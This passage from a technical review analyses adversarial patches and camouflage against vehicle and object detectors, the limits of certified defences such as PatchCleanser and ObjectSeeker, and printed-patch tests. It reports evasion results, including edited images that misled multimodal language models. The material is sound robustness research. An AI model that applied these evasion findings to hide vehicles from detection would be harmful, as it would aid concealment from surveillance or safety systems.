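A proof would then have to carry these ranges through the detector. As with interval bounds, separate ranges don't capture how values depend on each other, so they would include a chequered door even if every permitted scheme paints the door a single colour. A verifier can rule out some of these impossible combinations by tracking how each pixel depends on the paint. Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) present a later version of *Abstract Rendering* as a way to certify the neural networks that process such images.

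No published work appears to have certified a vehicle detector against a realistic range of full paint schemes. The median smoothing method of Chiang and colleagues certifies against changes to every pixel, but only very faint ones. *PBCAT* (2025) trains detectors to resist both patches and patterns that cover a whole object, which can improve measured robustness but doesn't guarantee it.

### Full-surface patterns in tests

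Recent attacks can make a detector much less accurate by changing only the vehicle's surface. In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a 3D model to design a car camouflage. The model separates the colour of the surface from the light falling on it, so they could test a pattern under many kinds of lighting before applying it to anything.

They evaluated it on 4,320 simulated images. These combined six weather and lighting conditions, four distances from 5 to 20 metres, ten camera heights from level to directly overhead, and 18 directions around the car. The table shows average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

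| Detector | Original car | Camouflaged car |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (used to design the pattern) | 52.5% | 2.3% |
| YOLOX | 74.0% | 3.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 57.1% | 2.2% |
| Mask R-CNN | 62.7% | 5.7% |
| Deformable DETR | 58.8% | 2.1% |
| PVT | 73.1% | 25.2% |
| DINO | 89.9% | 74.2% |
| GLIP | 93.9% | 67.5% |

Lou and colleagues designed the pattern against only one detector, but it almost eliminated correct detections by that detector and four others. DINO and GLIP, which they describe as vision foundation models, were much less affected. A pattern designed against those two might do more damage, so their results do not measure the worst case.

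The tests also give some support to the idea that a vehicle's shape protects it, although the views that are harder to attack are still not safe. Lou and colleagues found that three earlier camouflage methods all tended to fail when the car was viewed from the same directions. They attribute this to the car's shape and its unpainted parts. When they concentrated on these difficult views while designing their own pattern, the average precision of the first six detectors fell from 9.7% to 6.8%.

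The physical test used a 1:24 scale model car with printed stickers on it, photographed about 1,200 times from 20 to 50 centimetres away. YOLOv3's average precision fell from 91.3% to 28.4%. The camouflage worked best in normal light, where average precision was 18.5%, and worst in low light, where it was 36.4%. The effect is large, but the test used a scale model and the same detector that was used to design the pattern.

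Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, worked with photographs instead of a 3D model. They trained an image generator to recolour a vehicle to lower the detector's confidence while making the vehicle resemble its surroundings or something typical of the scene, such as grass or a building.

Faster R-CNN's average precision fell from 85.6% to 15–17% on everyday photographs, and from 98.3% to 18–28% on aerial ones. Blending in accounted for only part of the drop, since average precision on everyday photographs was still 65–67% when Fang and colleagues recoloured the vehicles without targeting the detector.

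The edited images also misled models that had not been used to design them. Fang and colleagues asked multimodal language models, which can answer questions about pictures, whether each image contained a vehicle. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to about 11% on the aerial images and from 87.5% to about 32% on the others.

These figures overstate what a painter could achieve. The generator makes a new edit for every photograph and does not model the vehicle's 3D shape or materials, so edits of the same car from two angles may not match a single paint scheme. The physical test projected the patterns onto small 3D-printed models in a nearly dark room. None of the 15 test images produced a detection above the confidence cutoff, but the cutoffs were high (0.948 for aerial scenes and 0.806 for the others), and some systems would report a vehicle at a much lower confidence.

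The attacker can also succeed with much less control over the pattern. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, uses fixed camouflage colours and changes only the positions of 256 points. Each part of the surface takes the colour of the nearest point, which produces angular patches like those on some military uniforms. The tests were digital and used people's clothing, not vehicles.

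The detector YOLOv10 had an average precision for people of 59% to 70% with random patterns, depending on the colours, and 26% to 29% with optimized patterns in the same colours. An attack can therefore be strong even with a limited set of colours. But replacing the whole set of colours removed nearly all of the effect, so the attack depends on the combination of colours and shapes. This could make it sensitive to printing errors.

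*When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) reports a smaller effect from a printable hull pattern tested on uncrewed boats. With full access to the detector, the attacker made it miss 6 of 33 boats in one case and 8 of 35 in another. The pattern never made the detector label a boat as a harmless type. The samples are small, and a boat is a different target from a car, but the results suggest that printable patterns vary in effectiveness.

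### Camouflage that armies use

Armies mostly hide vehicles with branches, nets and special covers, which are not optimized against a particular neural network. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) measured how well a detector finds vehicles hidden this way in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*.

They trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage and tested it on 303 real photographs of camouflaged vehicles, covering seven of those types. The table gives average precision over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The last column shows the results after they used an image-editing model, with no extra training, to add artificially camouflaged vehicles to the training images.

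| Test images | Ordinary training | With edited training images |
|---|---|---|
| No camouflage | 86.6% | 87.7% |
| All camouflage | 56.8% | 69.9% |
| Foliage | 54.1% | 74.2% |
| Netting | 60.4% | 74.8% |
| Multi-spectral covers | 75.4% | 70.9% |

Multi-spectral covers, which are meant to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor, have a smaller effect than foliage and nets. Stein and colleagues say this is because the covers change the surface but leave most of the shape visible, while foliage and nets break up the outline. The comparison is only approximate, because the photographs of multi-spectral covers show four types of vehicle instead of seven.

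The fall in average precision mainly reflects wrong labels, so it doesn't mean that the detector overlooked 30% of the vehicles. Most of the photographs are close-ups taken from the ground, in which the vehicles are still easy to see. Stein and colleagues say that the main difficulty was distinguishing similar types, such as one tank from another. The attack on the simulated car, by contrast, was designed to stop the detector reporting a car at all.

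Improvement from training is also easier to obtain here than against an adaptive attacker, who can optimize a new pattern against the retrained detector, because branches and nets don't change in response. Even covering parts of the training images with plain black bars raised the overall figure from 56.8% to 62.6%.

Foliage and nets also fall outside any certificate that covers only paint. They can extend beyond the vehicle's outline and hide its wheels, windows or gun barrel, which are fixed in the formula Mt + b. A certificate for them would have to allow many separate pieces of material, some outside the vehicle's outline.

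## Several patches and scattered camouflage elements

Nearly all published certificates cover only a single patch. PatchCleanser's proof extends to several patches with little change, but the number of predictions the defense requires grows very quickly with the number of patches.

### The cost of another patch with masks

To handle K patches, Xiang and colleagues replace each mask in PatchCleanser with a combination of K masks, so that at least one combination hides all the patches. The second round adds another K masks. An image is therefore certified only if the classifier is right under every combination of 2K masks, or four masks for two patches and six for three.

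The table shows the computation required with the default 36 masks. The combinations include repeated masks, so many produce identical images, and a program can skip the duplicates. The times are estimates based on the roughly 39 hours needed to certify 50,000 ImageNet images against one patch.

| Patches | Masks at a time | Combinations | Different masked images | Estimated time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
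| 1 | 2 | 666 | 666 | 3 seconds |
| 2 | 4 | 82,251 | 66,711 | 5 minutes |
| 3 | 6 | 4,496,388 | 2,391,495 | 3 hours |

The defense also becomes slower as the number of patches grows. If all the first-round predictions agree, it needs 36 predictions for one patch, 666 for two and 7,806 for three. At the speed Xiang and colleagues measured for 36 masks, defending against two patches would take about 12 seconds per image.

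Using more masks also hides more of the picture, a problem that faster computers would not solve. Each mask for a 32-pixel patch covers about 8% of an ImageNet photograph, so four masks can hide a third of it and six can hide almost half. Xiang and colleagues measured the effect on 500 images from each of three datasets. The table gives certified accuracy with a vision transformer.

| Dataset | One 1% patch | One 2% patch | Two 1% patches |
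|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 96.6% | 95.6% | 89.2% |
| ImageNet | 68.2% | 63.2% | 45.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 91.2% | 76.6% |

On ImageNet, doubling the area of a single patch costs 5 points, but dividing the larger area between two patches costs another 17.

PatchCURE reduces the computation needed for each extra combination, but its masks still hide information. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, it certified 53.4% of ImageNet images against one 32-pixel patch, but only 15.6% met MRCert's condition for attacked images, which is also the condition for two patches.

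### The cost of another patch with votes

A voting defense classifies the same bands of the image however many patches it expects, so its running time stays the same. Each patch uses up part of the winning margin instead. If one patch can touch Δ bands, K patches can touch at most KΔ, and the condition for a certificate becomes

n(c) > n(c′) + 2KΔ  for every other class c′

In an image 224 pixels wide, with 19-pixel-wide bands starting at every column, a 32-pixel patch touches 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of the 224 bands. The leading class needs a lead of more than 100 votes to withstand one patch and more than 200 to withstand two. Three patches would require a lead of more than 300, which is impossible with 224 votes.

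Narrower bands help only a little. Even with one-pixel bands, four 32-pixel patches would require a lead of more than 256. Small patches also use up the margin quickly, because the number of bands a patch touches depends on the width of the bands as well as the width of the patch. A sticker 7 pixels wide touches 25 of the 19-pixel bands, so five of them side by side rule out a certificate, even though they cover less than 0.5% of the image.

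This calculation assumes that no two patches touch the same band. Two patches placed one above the other would touch the same vertical bands and do no more damage than one, but the defender can't count on this because the attacker chooses the positions. Like PatchCURE, the voting defense that Zhou and colleagues tested certified no images against two 48-pixel patches.

### Why one large mask is not enough

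A defender could avoid all these combinations by using a single mask large enough to cover every piece. This works if the pieces are close together, but an attacker can put them at opposite ends of the object.

Suppose a car's box is 300 pixels wide and 120 high. One 20-pixel sticker is near the top left corner and another is near the bottom right, each 10 pixels from the two nearest edges of the box. The stickers cover about 2% of the box, but the smallest rectangle that contains both covers 78% of it. ObjectSeeker's ordinary masks would hide even more. Each one hides everything on one side of a line, so a mask that hides both stickers leaves at most a 10-pixel strip along one edge of the box.

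Two of ObjectSeeker's masks together can leave much more of the car visible, up to 240 of its 300 columns. One mask can hide everything up to the right edge of the first sticker, and the other can hide everything from the left edge of the second sticker onward.

### ObjectSeeker's test with two patches

Xiang and colleagues tested this idea on 200 VOC images with the detector YOLOR. They combined masks in pairs, using a set of 40 instead of the usual 120. Excluding pairs that are redundant or hide the whole image leaves 530. At the speed they reported for 40 masks, running the detector on all 530 would take about 10 seconds per image on one graphics card.

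The attacker had two square patches, each covering 0.5% of the image. The table compares the results with those for one 1% patch, which has the same total area.

| Patches | Far from the object | Close to the object | Over the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1% patch | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| Two 0.5% patches | 51.7% | 24.6% | 5.1% |

Clean average precision was 94.4% with and without the defense. The two rows are not perfectly comparable because the single-patch test used the full test set and more closely spaced lines. Part of the drop may therefore come from the smaller mask set.

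The proof is also incomplete, because a 600 by 1,000 pixel image has hundreds of billions of possible pairs of patch locations and Xiang and colleagues checked about 1 in 2,500. If a checked pair passes, no pattern in those two places can hide the object. This proves nothing about most of the other pairs, so 51.7%, 24.6% and 5.1% are not certified recall in the strict sense. A complete check with the same masks could lower these figures but not raise them.

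The reduction might be small, because moving a patch by a few pixels rarely changes which masks hide it. That depends only on which lines the patch crosses and which lines it lies between. With ten lines in each direction, the positions of a small patch fall into a few hundred groups. Testing one example of each pair of groups would take roughly 100,000 checks, so a complete proof for these masks looks feasible.

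### One, two and three patches in the benchmark

In their 2025 benchmark, Zheng and colleagues also tested the defenses against one, two and three patches from a published attack called T-SEA. The table gives the average precision of two detectors in detecting people with some of these defenses. The benchmark includes no three-patch results for the certified defenses.

| Defense | YOLOv3: 1 patch | 2 | 3 | Faster R-CNN: 1 patch | 2 | 3 |
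|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2% | 29.8% | 27.1% | 43.7% | 41.0% | 36.5% |
| NutNet | 87.4% | 84.0% | 82.1% | 86.1% | 83.6% | 81.4% |
| NAPGuard | 87.4% | 85.2% | 83.1% | 85.9% | 84.1% | 81.4% |
| PAD | 86.6% | 80.2% | 81.3% | 84.7% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | 78.4% | 74.8% | 72.6% | 74.2% | 71.5% | 67.3% |
| DIFFender | 69.4% | 67.2% | 68.0% | 68.3% | 66.2% | 65.7% |
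| SAC | 61.9% | 58.5% | 57.3% | 67.4% | 65.6% | 61.4% |
| DetectorGuard (certified) | 68.5% | 68.3% | – | 70.6% | 70.0% | – |
| ObjectSeeker (certified) | 69.2% | 68.9% | – | 71.5% | 71.0% | – |

The best uncertified defenses stay above 80% with three patches, while the certified ones reach 68% to 71% with one or two. Adding a second patch lowers the certified defenses' results by less than one point. But extra patches don't make this attack much stronger even without a defense, so the test is weak evidence of what an attacker could do with several patches designed to work together.

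Testing with T-SEA also doesn't show which defenses are safer, because T-SEA was not designed to bypass any of them. When Zheng and colleagues adapted attacks to the uncertified defenses, the results depended heavily on how each defense works. SAC, which uses a segmentation network to find patches, was easy to bypass. So was Local Gradient Smoothing, because an attacker can make the patch smoother.

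Two other defenses, Zmask and Jedi, were harder to bypass. Zmask flags unusually strong activity inside the network, and Jedi flags regions with unusually varied pixels. A patch that avoids these signs also tends to lose its effect on the detector. DIFFender's randomness made it harder to attack than NutNet, although NutNet scores more than 14 points higher in the table. So defenses can rank differently against a known attack than against an attacker who knows the defense.

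ObjectSeeker's 69% was also measured against only one attack. Its guarantee covers far fewer objects (10% to 23% when a single patch is on the object), but the uncertified defenses provide no guarantee for any object.

### DorPatch: many pieces that work together

*DorPatch* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack on defenses that rely on one small mask covering the whole patch. The attack scatters separate pieces, each at least 7 × 7 pixels, over the image. The attacker needs full access to the classifier but doesn't need to know which defense protects it.

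The attack first chooses the pieces' positions and shapes, with a penalty that stops them from clustering, and then optimizes their colours. Throughout, it prepares the pattern for a masking defense by blanking out random parts of the image and adjusting the pattern so that the remaining pieces still fool the classifier.

He et al. compared DorPatch with LaVAN, which uses one compact patch, and RP2, which uses scattered stickers but does not train them to withstand masking. The table shows results for a ResNet on ImageNet, with PatchCleanser configured for patches covering up to 3% of the image. The last column gives the share of attacked images that received both a wrong label and a certificate.

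| Attack | Area changed | Correct, undefended | Correct with PatchCleanser | Wrong but certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaVAN | 3% | 6.2% | 89.1% | 0.0% |
| RP2 | 3% | 0.0% | 56.4% | 0.8% |
| DorPatch | 3% | 4.4% | 10.2% | 49.8% |
| RP2 | 12% | 0.0% | 16.7% | 5.5% |
| DorPatch | 12% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 87.1% |

RP2 can evade PatchCleanser, although He and colleagues conclude that it cannot. In their own results, RP2 causes errors on more than four images in ten when it changes 3% of the image, and on most images when it changes 12%. However, it usually fails to get the wrong label certified, because some of the masks break up its pattern.

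These results are consistent with PatchCleanser's theorem, whose proof requires a mask that hides the whole patch. No such mask exists for DorPatch. The certificates on the wrong labels are still valid in a narrow sense, because adding one more small patch to the attacked image could not change those labels. But they don't cover the clean original, which differs from the attacked image by more than one allowed patch.

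Using more masks at a time does not solve the problem. When He and colleagues let PatchCleanser use two masks at once, its accuracy against DorPatch with a 3% budget rose only from 10.2% to 16.3%. They used a single round because they considered the full two-round version too slow. By their count, the full version needs about 198,000 predictions per image. This is higher than the figure in the first table because they count each set of four masks three times.

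A 3% budget is enough for about 30 pieces of the minimum size. With PatchCleanser's 36 masks, certifying against 18 or more patches would require the classifier to be right even with all 36 masks applied. Together the masks cover the whole image, so the classifier would have to label every image correctly from a blank picture.

The attack also worked in a small physical test. He and colleagues printed two photographs of street signs, stuck the printed pieces onto them and filmed the results from 0.4 and 0.7 metres away. With 12% of the image changed, PatchCleanser labelled at most 2.4% of the frames correctly.

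Training the classifier on attacked images offers some protection but no guarantee. On CIFAR-10, it raised one network's accuracy against DorPatch from 0.6% to 57.3% when the attack changed 3% of the image. The retrained network reached only 13.0% when the attack changed 12%.

All these tests used classifiers. Scattered pieces on a vehicle would pose the same problem for ObjectSeeker. The extreme case is paint covering the whole surface.

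### SpaNN: detecting several patches without a proof

*SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) avoids the growth in computation by looking inside the network for traces of patches instead of trying to cover them. It raises an alert if it finds an attack but doesn't recover the correct output.

SpaNN adds up the activity in the network's first layer at each position in the image. For each of 20 thresholds, from zero to 95% of the highest activity, it marks the positions whose activity exceeds the threshold and groups neighbouring marks into clusters. It then records the number of marks, the number of clusters, the average distance between marks within a cluster, and how much that distance varies between clusters. A small neural network uses the resulting 80 numbers to decide whether the image contains an attack.

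The number of patches doesn't affect how many steps SpaNN takes, so its running time stays roughly the same. The table shows how often SpaNN correctly distinguished clean images from successfully attacked ones. Byrd Victorica and colleagues trained it only on images with a single patch.

| Task and dataset | 1 patch | 2 patches | 4 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding people, INRIA | 90.2% | 95.1% | – |
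| Object detection, VOC | 86.1% | 91.2% | – |
| Classification, ImageNet | 96.7% | 96.6% | 97.3% |

Themis, an older method that assumes a single patch, fell from 97.7% to 57.8% on ImageNet as the number of patches rose from one to four. On INRIA, a version of ObjectSeeker that raises alerts reached 67.4% with one patch and 59.8% with two.

SpaNN was tested on up to four compact patches, which are much easier to find than dozens of small pieces designed to blend in. Byrd Victorica and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that penalizes a patch whenever SpaNN detects it. The patches' effect on the object detector fell faster than SpaNN's ability to detect them. But the attacker had only one pattern to optimize on each object. Several patches would give the attacker more freedom to make some harder to detect and others more effective.

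## Printed patterns and the digital certificate

The certificates described so far compare two digital images that are identical outside the patch. An attacker who prints a patch changes the physical scene, which a camera then turns into pixels. The proofs allow for more change inside the patch region than this attacker can cause, and for less change outside it.

### Inside the region

A certificate covers every possible pixel value inside the patch region, including those the camera records when the ink is faded, the light is dim or the view is slanted. *PatchCensor* (2021) notes that a worst-case guarantee for a given patch size also covers natural changes, which would include a splash of mud of that size.

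An attacker who prints a patch has less freedom than one who edits pixels directly, because a printer can't produce every colour and a distant camera averages away fine detail. Xiang and colleagues did not model printing or lighting for ObjectSeeker, and they call its certification "over-conservative" against physical attacks. An object without a certificate may therefore still be safe from any printed patch.

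The extra strictness is useful because attackers can show a patch on a screen instead of printing it. In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova and Shumitskaya (2026) displayed a patch on a phone and stopped a face-recognition camera from recognizing authorized users. Using a screen also let them drop the smoothness penalty that attackers use for printed patches. A certificate limited to one printer's colours might not cover such a pattern, but one that allows any pixel values does, provided the screen fits inside the region.

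### Outside the region

The proof assumes that no pixels change outside the region. It compares the attacked photograph with the clean image, which the same camera would have taken at the same moment without the patch. Fog or glare that would appear with or without the patch is part of the clean image. The proof fails when the patch changes pixels beyond its edges.

A printed patch can change pixels outside its own area in many ways. A glossy patch can reflect sunlight onto the paint beside it, and a raised board casts a shadow. Lens blur, image compression and resizing mix the colours on either side of the patch's edge. A large white patch can make an automatic camera shorten its exposure, which darkens the whole picture.

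Zhou and colleagues' theory for MRCert assumes that every image is either clean or a clean image with a patch. A photograph in which the patch has also brightened the car door next to it violates this assumption. *CertVLA* (2026), which certifies models that control robots from camera images, states the corresponding physical condition that everything the attacker visibly changes must fall inside the bounded region of the image.

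Blur that spreads a patch by a single pixel can invalidate the proof. PatchCleanser's 64-pixel masks for a 32-pixel patch start at columns 0, 33, 66 and so on. The second mask ends at column 96, so it just covers a patch in columns 65 to 96. The third mask starts one column too late to cover that patch. If blur spreads the patch into column 97, no mask covers all the affected pixels. The defense may still give the right answer, since a faint stripe rarely changes a label, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

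### How resizing and compression spread a patch

Suppose a camera records 1,120 × 1,120-pixel frames, and software shrinks them to 224 × 224 by averaging blocks of 5 × 5. A patch 160 pixels wide in the frame becomes 32 pixels wide if its edges line up with the blocks. If it covers columns 203 to 362, its edges fall inside blocks, and it affects 33 columns of the small image. The outermost two get 40% and 60% of their colour from the patch.

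Smoother resizing methods draw on more of the frame for each new pixel. Let P be the width of the patch in the frame, d the number of frame pixels that each new pixel draws on in one direction, and s the shrinking factor. The patch can then affect at most

⌈(P + d − 1) / s⌉

columns, by the same count as for PatchGuard's receptive fields. With s = 5, d is 5 for simple averaging, about 10 for a bilinear filter and about 20 for a bicubic one.

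JPEG compression can spread the patch's effect to nearby pixels before the image is resized. It processes brightness in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and often stores colour at half resolution, so each colour block covers 16 × 16 pixels. Changing one pixel can alter its whole block. A patch 160 pixels wide can touch 11 colour blocks across, which together span 176 pixels, and some decoders smooth colours across block edges, which carries the change slightly further.

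The table shows the resulting widths in the small image, and the masks that PatchCleanser would need with its usual 6 × 6 grid.

| Processing | Columns the patch can affect | Mask width |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 64 |
| Averaging | 33 | 64 |
| Bilinear filter | 34 | 65 |
| Bicubic filter | 36 | 67 |
| JPEG, then bicubic filter | 39 | 69 |

The defender can restore the proof by treating every pixel that the patch can affect as part of the patch. In the last row, this means preparing for a patch of 39 pixels instead of 32, with masks 5 pixels wider. If the software compresses the image after shrinking it, the masks must be even wider, at 77 pixels, because a 32-pixel patch can then touch three colour blocks, or 48 pixels.

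ObjectSeeker's masks could stay the same, and only its certification procedure would have to use the larger region.

Automatic exposure and video compression can both change every pixel in a frame, and no margin is large enough to cover that. An encoder with a fixed data limit may use more of it on a detailed patch and store the rest of the frame less accurately. It also copies blocks from earlier frames, so traces of the patch can appear elsewhere. A certificate would then have to cover a patch combined with small changes everywhere, which the masking proofs do not. A fixed exposure and uncompressed frames would avoid both problems.

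### A certificate in pixels is a minimum distance

A printed patch has a fixed size in metres, but a certificate limits its size in pixels. For a flat patch facing the camera, the two are related by

p = fL / D

where p is the patch's width in pixels, f the camera's focal length in pixels, L the patch's width in metres and D its distance. Halving the distance doubles p and so quadruples the patch's area in pixels. A certificate for patches up to p pixels wide therefore covers a printed patch only from the distance fL / p outwards.

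Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, simulated a drone camera with a focal length of about 711 pixels and images of 1,280 × 720. A square covering 1% of such an image is 96 pixels wide. A 2-metre decal reaches this width at

711 × 2 / 96 = 14.8 metres

so a certificate for 1% patches would not cover the decal at any shorter distance. If blur and compression can add 7 pixels, the decal itself may fill only 89, and the minimum distance rises to 16.0 metres.

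Printed patterns also tend to work best at close range. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, a decal fooled one model on 69.1% of vehicles seen from almost directly overhead at 19 to 30 metres, but on only 3.6% at 50 to 63 metres. A fixed pixel limit may therefore stop applying just as the attack becomes more effective.

The decal covers the same share of the vehicle at every distance, so a limit on patch size would model a physical attacker better if it were stated as a share of the vehicle's width instead of the image. ObjectSeeker could be certified under such a limit without changing its masks, although a distant vehicle may then be too small to detect on a masked image.

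### Decals limited to measured ink colours

To find out how far printing restricts an attacker, Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours. The printed colours were on average 46% less vivid than the requested ones. The researchers then designed two kinds of 2-metre roof decal with identical settings except for the colours, one using evenly spaced digital colours and the other using only colours the printer had reproduced.

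The decals were tested on 2,534 simulated views of three vehicles. The table gives the share of vehicles that each detector found without a decal but missed with one, averaged over three optimization runs. A decal of the same size with no adversarial design served as a comparison.

| Detector | Ordinary decal | Digital colours | Printable colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 3.4% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
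| Faster R-CNN | 1.1% | 3.4% | 2.7% |
| FCOS | 4.9% | 6.6% | 5.6% |
| YOLOv8n | 3.7% | 6.2% | 4.4% |

The adversarial designs added less than 3 percentage points to the effect of an ordinary decal. Researchers who test an attack without such a comparison can mistake the effect of covering part of a roof for the effect of the pattern.

Limiting the attack to printable colours weakened it slightly on detectors but strengthened it on three of six standard segmentation models, which label every pixel. On one of these, SegFormer-B0, the success rate rose from 10.6% to 14.7%. Shrestha and colleagues found that neither duller colours nor a smaller choice of colours explained the result. Certifying only against printable colours would therefore not necessarily mean defending against a much weaker attacker.

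Limiting several properties of the pattern together had a larger effect. With a 1.2-metre patch, the attack's success rate on SegFormer-B0 fell from 4.2% to 0.1% when the pattern also had to avoid fine detail and resemble an ordinary design.

The physical test used printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles, with camera distances scaled to represent flying heights. Each scene was photographed with and without the decal. Of the 24 pairs of photographs, 21 fell within the simulated range of heights, and RetinaNet detected the vehicle in all 21 despite the decal.

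Finding no successes in n independent trials gives a 95% upper bound on the success rate of

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or 13.3% for n = 21. Shrestha and colleagues compare this with a simulated rate of 12.1%, so the test can't show that printing weakened the attack. Even 13.3% may be too low, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera poses. If photographs from the same pose tend to give the same result, the effective number of trials is closer to seven, for which the formula gives 34.8%.

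The only success came from one of the three excluded pairs, taken at the closest distance. The detector's score for the vehicle fell from 0.570 to 0.356. One case is weak evidence, but it fits the finding from simulation that decals work better at close range.

### Printed patches on real cars

Woo and Lee tested attacks using full-size cars. Their roof patch measured about 1.19 × 0.84 metres, and their other main design used three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, on the ground around the car. The table shows how much of the detector's normal score for the presence of an object remained in the street scene, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

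| Placement | Random pattern, digital | Adversarial pattern, digital | Adversarial pattern, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 71% | 27% | 20–34% |
| Around the car | 79% | 14% | 43–75% |

The roof patch was the stronger attack when printed, although the strips had been stronger in digital tests. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on exact placement and on the surrounding road, while the roof patch moves with the car and stays visible. In a car park filmed from a drone, the roof patch reduced the detector's score to between 21% and 75% of normal.

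The printed trials produced 7,351 video frames but used only three cars and one detector, YOLOv3. They compared patched cars with bare ones, not with cars carrying a random print, so they don't separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the roof. The caption for the printed results also cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so the two papers may not be independent evidence.

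A certificate that covered both placements would hold whichever attack was stronger, so the change in ranking would not affect it. But a single-patch certificate does not cover the three strips, which surround the car on three sides.

Zheng and colleagues tested both attacks and defenses. They printed 30 patches designed to hide people and took 540 frames with a phone at 3, 6 and 9 metres, under five light levels and from many angles. The patches became less effective with distance, and average precision for people rose from about 60% to 85%. Brighter light also weakened the attack and improved the defenses. The defenses did worst when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera, where average precision was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles.

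Defenses that did well on digital patches generally did well on printed ones too, and Zheng and colleagues show Local Gradient Smoothing and NAPGuard removing a printed patch. PAD was an exception. It found the patches but often mistook people for patches and erased the people too, so it fell behind many other defenses.

### Testing a certified defense on printed patches

When discussing the printed patches, Zheng and colleagues name only uncertified defenses. Their results for DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker come from a separate digital test. Woo and Lee did not test any defense, and neither did Shrestha and colleagues.

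The printed DorPatch pieces that defeated PatchCleanser were scattered over the image, so PatchCleanser's certificate did not cover them. No published study appears to have tested a certified classifier or object detector against a printed patch that its certificate was meant to cover.

Such a test could use pairs of photographs, like those of the model vehicles. The tester would photograph a scene without a patch, certify the objects in it, then add a printed patch and photograph the scene again with the same exposure. Subtracting one photograph from the other would show how far the patch's influence spreads, and therefore how wide the margin must be. Sensor noise and small movements would also cause differences, even without a patch, so the tester would need repeated photographs of the unchanged scene as well.

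If a patch hid a certified object, the cause would be a change outside the region, an oversized patch, or a software mistake, rather than an error in the theorem. The photographs could help to distinguish these causes.

A run of successes would be weaker evidence. If 60 certified objects in independent scenes were all still detected, the formula above would put the failure rate below about 5% for that camera and that way of choosing patches. That result would not extend the guarantee to other patches or cameras, and an attacker could look for a patch, such as a mirror or a bright screen, that changes more of the image outside its edges than the tested patches did.

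## Small vehicles and aircraft in overhead images

Drones and satellites photograph wide areas, so each vehicle fills only a tiny part of the image. *DOTA* (2017) introduced a collection of 2,806 overhead images, each about 4,000 × 4,000 pixels, with 188,282 labelled objects. Detectors usually process such images in smaller tiles. Even a patch limited to 1% of a tile can be much larger than a car.

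### A patch nine times the size of the car

Suppose a car measures 24 × 48 pixels in a 1,024 × 1,024 tile. This size is fairly typical, as *Enhanced Detection of Tiny Objects in Aerial Images* (2025) gives an average area of about 1,458 pixels for small vehicles in a version of DOTA. If the car is 4.5 metres long, each metre spans about 10.7 pixels. The table compares the car with a patch covering 1% of the tile and with the 1.19 × 0.84 metre printed roof patch from the tests on real cars.

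| Object | Size in pixels | Share of the tile | Area relative to the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 24 × 48 | 0.11% | 1 |
| Printed roof patch | 13 × 9 | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| 1% patch | 102 × 102 | 1% | 9 |

The 1% patch would be a square 9.6 metres wide on the ground. It could cover the whole car, so no defense can usefully certify the car against a 1% patch that can be placed anywhere. The roof patch covers only a tenth of the car, so a certificate against it is at least possible.

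### Lines that miss the car

ObjectSeeker's default 30 lines in each direction are ⌈1,024 / 31⌉ = 34 pixels apart in this tile. The car is 48 pixels long, so at least one line always crosses its length. But it is 24 pixels wide, and in about a third of positions its width fits between two neighbouring lines.

A patch can then defeat the certificate without touching the car. For example, a car might occupy columns 480 to 503, between the lines at 476 and 510. If a 102-pixel patch starts at column 504 and extends past both ends of the car, every mask that hides the patch also hides the whole car. If the patch started at column 510 instead, the mask covering everything from that column onwards would hide the patch and leave the car fully visible. A gap of at least 33 pixels between the car and the patch always contains a line.

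The roof patch causes similar difficulties. If it is in the middle of the roof, for about one in five positions of the car relative to the lines, every mask that hides the patch also hides the whole car.

Lines every 5 pixels would solve the geometric problem. A mask could then remove a patch right beside the car while hiding at most 4 columns of the car, and a mask hiding the centred roof patch could leave 14 to 18 of the car's 48 rows visible. The detector would still have to recognize the car from those few rows. This spacing needs 204 lines in each direction, or 816 masked images per tile, which would take about 15 seconds on one graphics card at the speed Xiang and colleagues measured on slightly larger images. A full DOTA image needs 25 tiles if they overlap enough to show every car whole, so it would take more than six minutes.

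### What the results on larger objects imply

In Xiang and colleagues' tests on COCO, 47.2% of objects were smaller than the 1% patch. Almost none of these could be certified against a patch on the object, so nearly all of the 15.5% certified recall must come from the larger 52.8%, about 29% of which were certified. Certified recall would be close to zero on overhead tiles where almost every object is smaller than the patch.

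Small objects are easier to certify when the patch is far away. About 45% of objects in KITTI were smaller than DetectorGuard's patch, which covered 0.6% of the image, yet ObjectSeeker certified 82.3% of KITTI objects against distant patches. Even if it certified every larger object, it must also have certified well over half of the smaller ones. But an object covering 0.6% of the image is more than five times as large as the example car.

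Xiang and colleagues also plotted certified recall by object size, but their smallest group includes all objects that take up 0% to 5% of the image, so the plot doesn't show certified recall for objects that take up only 0.1%.

### Crops, tiles and smaller patch limits

The table compares ways to adapt ObjectSeeker to small vehicles. The conclusions about validity follow from ObjectSeeker's proof, and the run counts include one run on each unmasked image.

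| Change | Detector runs per tile | Is the proof still valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Lines every 5 pixels | 817 | Yes |
| 25 fixed, overlapping crops, enlarged four times | about 3,000 | Yes |
| Crops around vehicles the detector has found | varies | No |
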